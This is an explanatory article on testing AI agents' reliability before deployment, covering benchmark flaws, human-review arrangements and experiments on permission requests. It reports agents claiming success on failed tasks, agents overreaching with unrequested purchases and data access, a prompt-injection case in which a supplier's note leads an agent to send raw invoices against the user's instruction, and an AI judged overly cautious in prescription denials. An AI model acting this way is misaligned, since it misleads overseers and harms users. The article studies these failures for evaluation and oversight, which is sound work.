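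Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its attempts vary more. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. This makes little difference to a traveller whose booking is correct, but it makes an agent's actions harder to audit.

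Most agents handled technical faults well but rephrased requests less well. The researchers found this counterintuitive, but the fault test was easier than it looks. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times with rising odds of success, so only about 2% of calls end in an error the agent has to handle.

Sensitivity to wording is more worrying for people without technical training, who don't write requests the way benchmark designers do. On GAIA, the models kept between 66% and 100% of their success rate when the wording changed. The model with the highest overall reliability on that benchmark kept 77%, so typos and abbreviations cut its success rate from 68.5% to about 53%.

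Recent models have become much better calibrated, but they have not become reliably better at discrimination, which means reporting less confidence in the decisions they get wrong. The shop needs discrimination to choose which refund decisions a person should check. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every refund decision and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for making that choice.

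Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 on the airline tasks. On GAIA it had the highest success rate of the 15 models but the lowest discrimination, 0.57. GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 0.72 on the airline tasks and 0.76 on GAIA. An organisation that plans to review only the cases in which its agent has low confidence should check this figure first.

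On τ-bench, the researchers looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common across all models. Newer models broke far fewer rules. GPT-5.5 broke at least one in about 6% of cases, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku. At GPT-5.5's rate, a shop with 300 requests a month would have about 19 in which the agent broke a rule, if its requests were as hard as the test cases.

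The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but some models' violations look more severe on the dashboard. GPT-5.5's, for example, averaged 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation scores 0.5 and a high one scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe behind good results elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it means nobody should read the overall score alone. Claude 3 Haiku failed four in five airline tasks and broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of cases, yet its overall reliability score was 0.70.

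### How far the findings reach

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. Each task is worth almost four percentage points, so the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the table is less than one task. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. Commercial products use other scaffolds and might behave quite differently.

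The paper lists further limits. The language model that judged violations can make mistakes, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. Setting the randomness to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best success rate. The study did not test deliberate attacks, so a high robustness score is no evidence that an agent would ignore instructions planted in a refund request.

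Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability unless an agent succeeds almost every time. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and one that succeeds 99% of the time on average has an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. At an average of 80%, though, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

Rabanser and colleagues also reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve. In the meantime, two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are an example. Astra may be steadier because it is more capable in some broader sense, which would partly support the objection, but a buyer who saw only their average scores would have thought the two models equal.

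Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday party would rather not get the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users ignore any measure that conflicts with their purpose. But few people would want the outcome of a refund or booking to vary.

### Errors in the tests themselves

A benchmark can also give a wrong score because its tasks are faulty. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found problems in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and answers that contradicted the airline's own policy. The Princeton study therefore used only the other 26.

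Removing the faulty tasks has a large effect on scores. As of June 2026, Princeton's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 clean ones, which implies that it passed only about a third of the faulty tasks. Its calibration score also rose, from 0.56 to 0.77. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* entry, the maintainers now mark the original τ-bench as outdated and released corrected tasks as τ³-bench in March 2026. Coding tests have had similar trouble. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that this popular coding benchmark was no longer very useful. Some of its problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI examined rejected correct code.

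Faulty answer keys tend to make agents look worse than they are. Other flaws flatter them. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, took 84 passes that agents had earned on a benchmark of professional work and put each through four checks:

- Does the benchmark's own grader give the same result when it runs again?
- Can the answer be traced to something that the agent computed or read?
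- Is the agent's final report of what it did true?
- Do five repeat attempts stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail)?

Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) survived all four checks. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes survived, and unstable results were the main reason for rejection. The checks are strict enough to reject a pass if nobody could rerun the grader, so the other 65 passes were not necessarily all undeserved. Still, every model had some passes with no traceable work behind them, and some agents claimed success on tasks they had failed.

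Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks did not stay in one band over five attempts. Sediqin and colleagues also cite an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent's score moved by up to six points depending on which run the researchers counted. A company can therefore report a score several points higher by publishing its best run, without improving its agent.

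### Questions to ask of a published score

People without technical training can't rerun a benchmark, but they can ask a seller what a score refers to.

- *How many attempts did the agent get at each task, and which ones counted?* Li and colleagues' August 2026 results for the model Qwen3.8-27B could support three very different headlines. It solved 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, succeeded on 52% of attempts, and solved 11% of tasks every time. Someone who will ask once should look at the 52%. A shop that needs the same request to get the same answer every time should look at the 11%.
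- *How similar are the tasks to mine?* GPT-5.5 was much steadier on airline requests than on open-ended questions. Princeton's *Key Findings* page warns that a reliability score from a single benchmark can mislead for this reason. A traveller learns little from a coding score.
- *What exactly did the testers run?* A score for a model is not a score for a product built on it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence must come from the exact configuration in use, including the model's instructions and tools.
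- *How many tasks were there, and has anyone checked the answers?* By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 26 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of about 11%. The version of the benchmark matters too, since a score on the original τ-bench includes tasks with wrong answers.
- *What happened when the agent failed?* An agent that stops and asks for help fails less expensively than one that refunds the wrong customer. A single success rate treats these as the same.
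- *Who chose the pass mark, and when?* *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the tests begin and reporting each measure separately. Otherwise a seller can look at the results first and advertise whichever measure came out best.

Buyers can answer only some of these questions from most sellers' headline scores. How much the gaps matter depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable working alone. So before a shop lets an agent pay refunds unsupervised overnight, it needs to see how the agent handles the shop's own refund requests.

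## Testing an agent on an organisation's own cases

An organisation can test an agent on its own past cases, because it already knows which answers were right. In September 2026 Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, published a procedure for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that organisations rarely need an agent to work entirely alone, so they need to know how much of its work people must review before the agent and its reviewers are reliable enough together, and what that costs. Scale AI gains if companies adopt such tests, but anyone can check the paper's reasoning.

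### From past cases to a decision

The shop could qualify its refund agent in six steps.

1. Define success. The shop might require the right amount, paid to the right customer, after an identity check. A correct refund that skipped the check would then count as a failure.
2. Collect cases in the mix that the agent will meet, with the right answer to each. Requests about the same faulty kettle belong in one group.
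3. Run the agent on every case with payments switched off. Record each decision and how confident the agent was.
4. On half of the cases, choose a rule for which decisions go to a person. The shop might find that reviewing every decision below 90% confidence is the cheapest way to reach its target.
5. Freeze the rule.
6. Apply it to the other half, and accept the agent only if the lower confidence bound on reliability clears the target.

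The lower confidence bound allows for luck. At the usual 95% level, it exceeds the true reliability in at most one test in twenty. The shop needs the second half of the cases because anyone who tries enough rules on the same cases will eventually find one that fits them by chance. For the same reason, a shop whose agent fails needs new cases to test an adjusted rule.

### Why equally accurate agents need different amounts of review

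Let c be the share of cases that the shop accepts without review, a the agent's accuracy on that share, and h the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

and the review rate is 1 − c. Suppose two agents each get 80% of refund requests right, the shop's target is 95%, and h is 98%.

| | Agent that flags doubtful cases well | Agent that flags them poorly | The same poor flagger with more review |
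|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review (c) | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Accuracy on those cases (a) | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Reliability (R) | 95.2% | 88.2% | 95.2% |
| Review rate | 30% | 30% | 80% |

The first agent makes most of its errors in the 30% of cases where it reports low confidence. The second agent's confidence is nearly useless, since even its most confident decisions are right only 84% of the time. Out of 300 requests a month, staff would review 90 for the first agent and 240 for the second, and about 14 wrong decisions would remain with either agent.

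Neither arrangement would be likely to pass the final step, because 95.2% is too close to the 95% target. If 300 held-out requests gave exactly these figures, the lower bound would be about 93% for both agents. Establishing that the first agent's 95.2% is above the target would take more than 25,000 requests. The shop would do better to have staff review more cases. If they reviewed half of the first agent's cases and the agent got 97% of the others right, R would be 97.5% and the lower bound about 96%.

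### Sixteen systems and one clinical audit

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 750 audits of patient records. In one scenario, the agent decides whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It finds the scan time and the relevant blood tests, then applies the clinical standard. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives citations and a confidence percentage.

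The researchers ran 16 systems on every case. For each system, they used 375 cases to choose a review rule and the other 375 to test it. The results below use a reliability target of 76% and assume that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Only the accuracy figures come from the first 375 cases, and the rest come from the second.

| System | Accuracy alone | Review rate | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Passed? |
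|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Its discrimination, a measure the Princeton researchers also used, was 0.60, compared with 0.68 for Sonnet 5. The gap in review rates depended on the target and on what counted as a failure. With a target of 80%, the review rate was 59.2% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. When the researchers kept the 76% target but also counted serious procedural faults as failures, the rates were 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

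GLM-5.2 did not pass, although it tied for the highest accuracy, needed the least review, and had an estimated reliability just above the target. The lower bound on its reliability was well below the target, and the researchers calculate that it would have needed a review rate of 32% to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five different levels of confidence, which left few review rules to choose from. The only rule that met the requirement on the first half of the cases sent every case to a person.

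Across the 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination had almost no correlation (−0.12). Xue, Chatrath and Zhu conclude in *Introducing READY* that accuracy and knowing when to escalate are different skills. The correlation is a rough estimate because it comes from only 16 systems, but a buyer can't infer one skill from the other.

Choosing a rule that barely meets the target is a mistake. In tests over a range of targets, 95% of the rules chosen to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases also met it on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without the margin.

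An organisation can also choose what people review by the type of answer or case, as well as by the agent's confidence. The researchers tried a rule that sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person, along with any yes or no given with low confidence. They expected it to waste reviewers' time, but over the same range of targets it needed slightly less review on average than using confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%), because the indeterminate answers were wrong more often. The shop could likewise send every dispute over damaged goods to staff, however confident the agent is.

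The definition of success had a larger effect. About 22% of all runs contained a serious procedural fault, though some of these still produced a correct answer. Counting these runs as failures raised the average review rate from 53% to 70%.

The study covers one kind of work, and 76% is a low target for a shop that wants 95%. It treats every failure as equally bad, although the framework lets an organisation add a separate limit on severe losses. It also tests only review that happens after the agent finishes and before anything takes effect, as when a refund waits for approval. Chatrath and colleagues leave to future work the case where staff correct an agent halfway through a task, which is harder because each correction changes what the agent does next.

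### The assumption about reviewers

Nobody reviewed any cases in this study, which instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. The results depend heavily on that assumption. The average review rate would rise from 53% to 76% if reviewers were right only 80% of the time, and fall to 39% if they were always right.

Reviewers' accuracy also limits what any arrangement can achieve, since R cannot exceed h unless the agent is more accurate than the reviewers on the cases it keeps. Xue and colleagues report that every system ended up with full review when the target was about 85%. This was partly because the five-point margin required a rule to score 90% on the first half of the cases, which only full review could do. On the second half, Sonnet 5 reached an estimated 85.6% with people reviewing fewer than a third of the cases.

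Chatrath and colleagues make the assumption checkable by reporting a break-even value, the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the agent would still pass under the same rule. It was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so a hospital whose reviewers are 85% accurate could use Sonnet 5 with review but not GPT-5.6-Luna. GLM-5.2 had no break-even value because reviewers saw so few of its cases that it would have failed even if they had made no errors.

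The shop can do the same calculation. Ignoring the allowance for luck, 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3h must reach 0.95 for its better agent, so h must be at least 97.3%. If staff get only 90% of the cases they review right, R falls to 92.8% with that agent and to 88.8% with the poor flagger, which depends more on its reviewers because it sends them more cases.

To measure h, the shop can mix cases with known answers into the review queue. By the 3/n rule, staff would have to get about 110 in a row right to establish 97.3%. The test cases should be ones the agent would flag, since those are likely to be harder than average. They should also include the agent's proposed answer, because people can miss a mistake in it even when they would have got the case right themselves.

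### Giving an agent authority in stages

Old cases can't show how an agent will cope with missing data or unreliable connections to other software. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, therefore recommends "shadow mode", in which the agent works on real or realistic cases alongside the existing process but has no external effects. The guide calls this the most important discipline in its 90-day plan. Shadow mode can also reveal corrections that employees have been making without anyone noticing.

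The next stage is limited authority, such as paying simple refunds of up to $50. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what would stop such a rollout. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, recommends widening authority only after repeated evidence from both stages, not just because the model is more capable.

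*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer support system at T-Tech that went through similar stages. At first, the company only recorded what staff did, typically for a week or more. The system then suggested actions, which staff accepted or corrected. Finally, it acted alone, but only when a second model rated an action's chance of being correct above a threshold. T-Tech set the threshold using staff's past decisions, so that staff would have accepted, say, 90% of the actions that passed.

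In live use, the system completed 45% of sessions without staff. Staff spent an average of 139 seconds per customer, compared with 227 when they worked unaided, and quality did not change significantly in blind ratings. In the earlier suggestion stage, staff accepted 87% of proposed clicks but only 51% of proposed messages to customers. A firm can use such figures to decide which actions to hand over first, though acceptance is an imperfect measure of accuracy because about 37% of rejections came from personal preference or concerned optional steps.

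A prescription scheme in Utah has moved more slowly. Doctronic uses AI to process prescription renewals under a special agreement with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes three phases, and in the first a clinician must authorise every request.

Published accounts of Utah's prescription renewal pilot disagree about how much doctors check before the AI gets more freedom. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 after the fact. Fortune (2026) reports that they review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then 10% of later interactions. The difference matters because, by the 3/n rule, 250 faultless renewals put the failure rate below about 1.2% only for the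 mix of medicines among them.

The scheme was still in its first phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. With second opinions included, agreement was 97%. The higher figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed a recommendation only when the first had not approved it, so second opinions could only raise the rate. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

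Doctors also considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials, which would also help the shop spot wrongful refusals.

Introducing the scheme in careful stages did not settle whether it should have started. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the scheme only after its launch, called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the scheme going and set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the state's experiment also included pilots by three other companies.

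### Testing again after a change

Not every change calls for a complete new test. Chatrath and colleagues set out what to do in each case:

- If only the target, the cost of review or the assumed accuracy of reviewers changes, the organisation can recalculate from its saved results.
- If the definition of success changes, it can mark the saved runs again, provided the records contain everything that the new definition needs.
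- If the model, tools or mix of cases changes materially, it has to run the agent again and repeat the whole test.

A newer model may need more review. In the clinical audit, GPT-5.5 was 75.7% accurate and needed a review rate of 21.3%, while GPT-5.6-Sol was 73.1% accurate and needed 32.5%. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but an organisation still can't assume that its old review rule suits a new model, because the two models may be right at different rates when each is 90% confident.

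The shop should therefore keep a set of cases for retesting. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests using records from shadow mode, because they reflect real work. Average scores alone are not enough to compare a new version with the old one. A new version that corrects 12 old errors and makes 9 new ones has a slightly better average, but the new errors might all be large payments. The shop also needs to add fresh cases over time, because a set repeatedly used to improve the agent no longer counts as held-out.

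At T-Tech, when a warning sign appears in one kind of request, the system stops acting alone on that kind only and goes back to making suggestions. The company then retrains its models on recent work and sets the threshold again before automation resumes. T-Tech trains its own models, so it chooses when they change. A shop that rents a model may get less notice of changes, but it can still hold every payment for approval until the new version has passed testing.

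Changes to an agent's instructions or tools need testing too. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a company that tests such changes in controlled environments before releasing them to all users. Doctronic may soon need similar tests, because its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. The first-phase results would be weak evidence about the extra approvals, because the earlier version did not recommend renewal in those cases.

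### Firms without labelled cases

A small firm may have no record of which past decisions were right. It can create one in shadow mode if staff decide each case before seeing the agent's answer and a second person settles any disagreement.

Staff can also judge the agent's answers directly. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method for systems in which one model proposes an answer, another scores it, and the system tries again if the score is too low. The method tests possible rules for releasing answers without review, and staff judge only the answers that such a rule would release. It approves a rule if their judgements show that its error rate is below a set limit, then picks the approved rule that appears to automate the most work. Unlike R, this limit doesn't depend on how well people review the remaining cases after launch, but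 staff must judge the pilot answers correctly.

If the firm chooses a single rule in advance and sets a 5% limit on the error rate, 59 correct answers in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). If one answer is wrong, the firm needs 93 in total. Comparing several rules at once requires more answers. Cho and Sun prove that the number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so an agent with a 3% error rate needs roughly four times as many as one with 1%. Running the AI more often can't replace these judgements.

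In their test on questions about financial reports, the share of work the system could do without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as judgements accumulated, which still left about three-quarters of the questions for people to handle. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well under the 5% limit. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores from the second model either exceeded the limit or automated at most 1.3% of the work.

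For a firm that can't spare the time for this, *The Integrator Advantage* offers a rougher guide. It classes simple, well-defined jobs, such as sorting support requests, as suitable for automation once the firm has audit and escalation in place. It advises using agents only to assist where the data are uncertain or the work requires human judgement, and lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid. That may be too strict for a $20 refund, but following it adds little work, since the agent can prepare the refund and a member of staff need only approve the payment.

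## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before paying, sending or deleting anything. This protects people only if they refuse the requests they should. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability and user control. Comparing designs can't show how people respond to requests, but several experiments have now tested this.

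### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted an inbox and calendar, got its user to the airport and wrapped up the trip plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for those tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants worked under one of three designs:

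- **Per-action approval** (34 people): they allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated review** (44 people): a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged each action in advance. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules** (35 people): before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up travel times, ran automatically.

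| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the order of the actions, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Standing rules let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person than per-action approval did. Most of the necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

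Standing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% compared with per-action approval, but they did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, with a 95% interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Since people set their rules only once, the saving might grow over weeks of use, as Yan expects, but the experiment covered a single day.

The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to participants, so these actions went ahead only if a person allowed them. The result shows that a correct warning from the reviewer isn't enough if the person then presses "allow". Automated reviewers in real products sometimes miss dangerous actions, but this experiment didn't measure how often.

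### Why people's own rules protected them less

The 35 participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into requests for approval. Participants approved 133 of those requests, which accounts for 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

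They were more likely to approve each of the seven actions than people under the other two designs:

| Share of requests approved | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
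| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These rates are not directly comparable, because people in the standing-rules group who firmly opposed an action could choose "never" and would then not see the request. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 46 actions that never reached a person counted as refusals, the group would have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

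Yan's data do not show why this happened. People who have just written rules may feel they have already taken precautions, but nobody has tested this explanation. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for most categories. A "never" rule on spending, for example, would have stopped the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But every action involving private information in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing participants needed. Even so, 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for this category and then approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests. They could not have known in advance that the assistant would not need this information.

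Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted any action that went beyond the task as overreach, even if the participant wanted it. A traveller who hadn't thought of insurance, for example, might be glad of the offer. But before the simulated day began, participants had also said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. In the standing-rules group, they later approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had ruled out. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a safeguard that depends on a later click gives them little protection if they changed their minds carelessly.

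The experiment put no real money or data at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after months of requests. The three designs differed in several ways at once, including when people decided and how broad each decision was, so the result applies to each design as a whole and doesn't prove that writing one's own rules makes people less careful. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later than the others. Among the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom had standing rules, the gap with per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points.

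In real products, software also has to recognise which actions count as spending or deleting. The simulation avoided this difficulty because Yan had labelled every action correctly. In a separate test on 120 tools, a language model did the labelling, and a "never" rule based on its labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### What a request should tell people

Yan's requests were already in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved. Even with those details, some harmful actions look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor.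 The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their instruction.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
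| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version quotes the user's instruction and shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It also links to the steps that support this. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to decide whether it is one.

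Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weaker. After adjustment, this arrangement led to 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals than the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. It did not help with harmful requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 both with this arrangement and with the full log.

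Only 20 people used each version, and harmful requests were far more common than they would be in normal use. Claude Code users, for instance, approve about 93% of requests. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may read the next one less carefully than a volunteer who sees a harmful one every other time.

A statement of consequences is also only as accurate as the software that produces it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where the contents of each file came from, flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions in a test without human participants. When the researchers let it block actions by itself, a small model carried out a harmful action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, while the number of harmless runs the model completed fell only from 104 to 100. So where a user has stated a clear limit and software can check it, blocking the action may protect them better than asking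 them to approve it. However, the monitor had a complete record of what the agent did, which many real systems lack.

Commands are even harder for non-experts to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was that the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A command that runs a script can look routine even though the script could do almost anything.

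### Sharing data and reusing approvals

People also have to decide what data an agent may access. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected valid responses from 203 people, who were asked to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which pieces of personal data it could share for tasks such as booking travel. A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not need, and the researchers warned participants to watch for this.

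Participants shared too much far more often than too little, and only 3% never shared too much. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed the task required it, and still did so 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. They were more careful with sensitive data, but sometimes withheld it even when the task needed it, as they did with Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases.

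Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict people's choices, so that an assistant could ask less often. It learned from each person's earlier decisions and from those of people who had chosen similarly. Its predictions matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time. For the quarter or so of cases where it was most confident, they matched 94.4% of the time. But because the model learns from people's choices rather than from what a task requires, an assistant that relied on accurate predictions would automatically overshare for someone who routinely shares too much.

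In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of approval requests by letting people set limits on an approval and reuse it. Many agents offer an "always allow" button that covers everything a tool can do, so someone who clicks it for one file search may also be approving a search of their private documents. Their software instead lets the user allow all searches within one folder, or emails with certain attachments to certain recipients. Anything outside those limits triggers a new request.

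Sixteen people completed three tasks with this software and three with ordinary approval buttons. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions when that option had limits and in 13.3% when it did not. Because of their earlier approvals, 41.9% of the agent's tool calls went ahead without another request. Fifteen of the 16 preferred the version with limits.

This may explain why so many of Yan's participants chose "ask". A rule about all spending has to cover cases nobody has thought of, whereas a bounded approval starts from a case the user can see. Yan similarly suggests that repeated approvals of messages to one person could become a rule for that person only. But the two experiments used different people and tasks. Most of Li, Khabra and colleagues' participants used agents every day, and the comparison of buttons measured which permissions people chose, not how many harmful actions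 they stopped.

Participants also wrote their own limits that no later approval could override, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else. The software enforced 45 of the 48 limits correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to apply.

### Asking people to check the plan

An agent can also ask for approval earlier, by showing its plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this in the 248-person experiment mentioned earlier, whose six simulated tasks included paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could correct each step as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed at the start.

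Editing reliably improved only one of the three flawed plans. In that plan, the user had asked for two currency exchanges, but the agent had put both into one step, so it carried out only one. Editing raised the share of people who got the right result from zero to between 10% and 13%. The second plan got slightly worse when people edited it, and the third hardly changed.

Editing also made all three correct plans worse on average. In the alarm-setting task, the agent succeeded for 89% to 95% of people who did not edit the plan and for 75% to 82% of those who could edit it.

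Correcting individual steps raised the success rate from about 5% to about 23% on the trip to Japan, where the plan was right but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all six tasks, however, none of the four arrangements produced reliably more correct results than the others. Taking part in both stages was more mentally demanding.

The researchers had hoped that involvement would calibrate people's trust, so that they trusted the agent when it was right and distrusted it when it was wrong. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports that the experiment found this kind of effect, but the original results don't support that. Involvement had a reliable effect on calibrated trust only in the alarm task, where the effect was harmful. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. A flawed plan can look sensible, and working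 on it does not necessarily reveal the flaw.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since overtaken, so its success rates are out of date. The currency error also broke the rule of one action per step, which participants had learned only in a short tutorial. But editing remains a problem with better models, because if most of an agent's plans are already correct, most of a user's changes will be to plans that didn't need them. A traveller will probably do better checking a plan against specific requirements, such as the date and the budget, than looking for ways to improve it.

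### Working out when to ask

If people can check only some steps, the agent needs a way to choose them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents, which mostly worked through a whole task before showing the result. Participants tended to follow the same cycle:

1. **Confirm:** they compared the result with what they had asked for.
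2. **Diagnose:** if it was wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first error.
3. **Correct:** they told the agent what to change.
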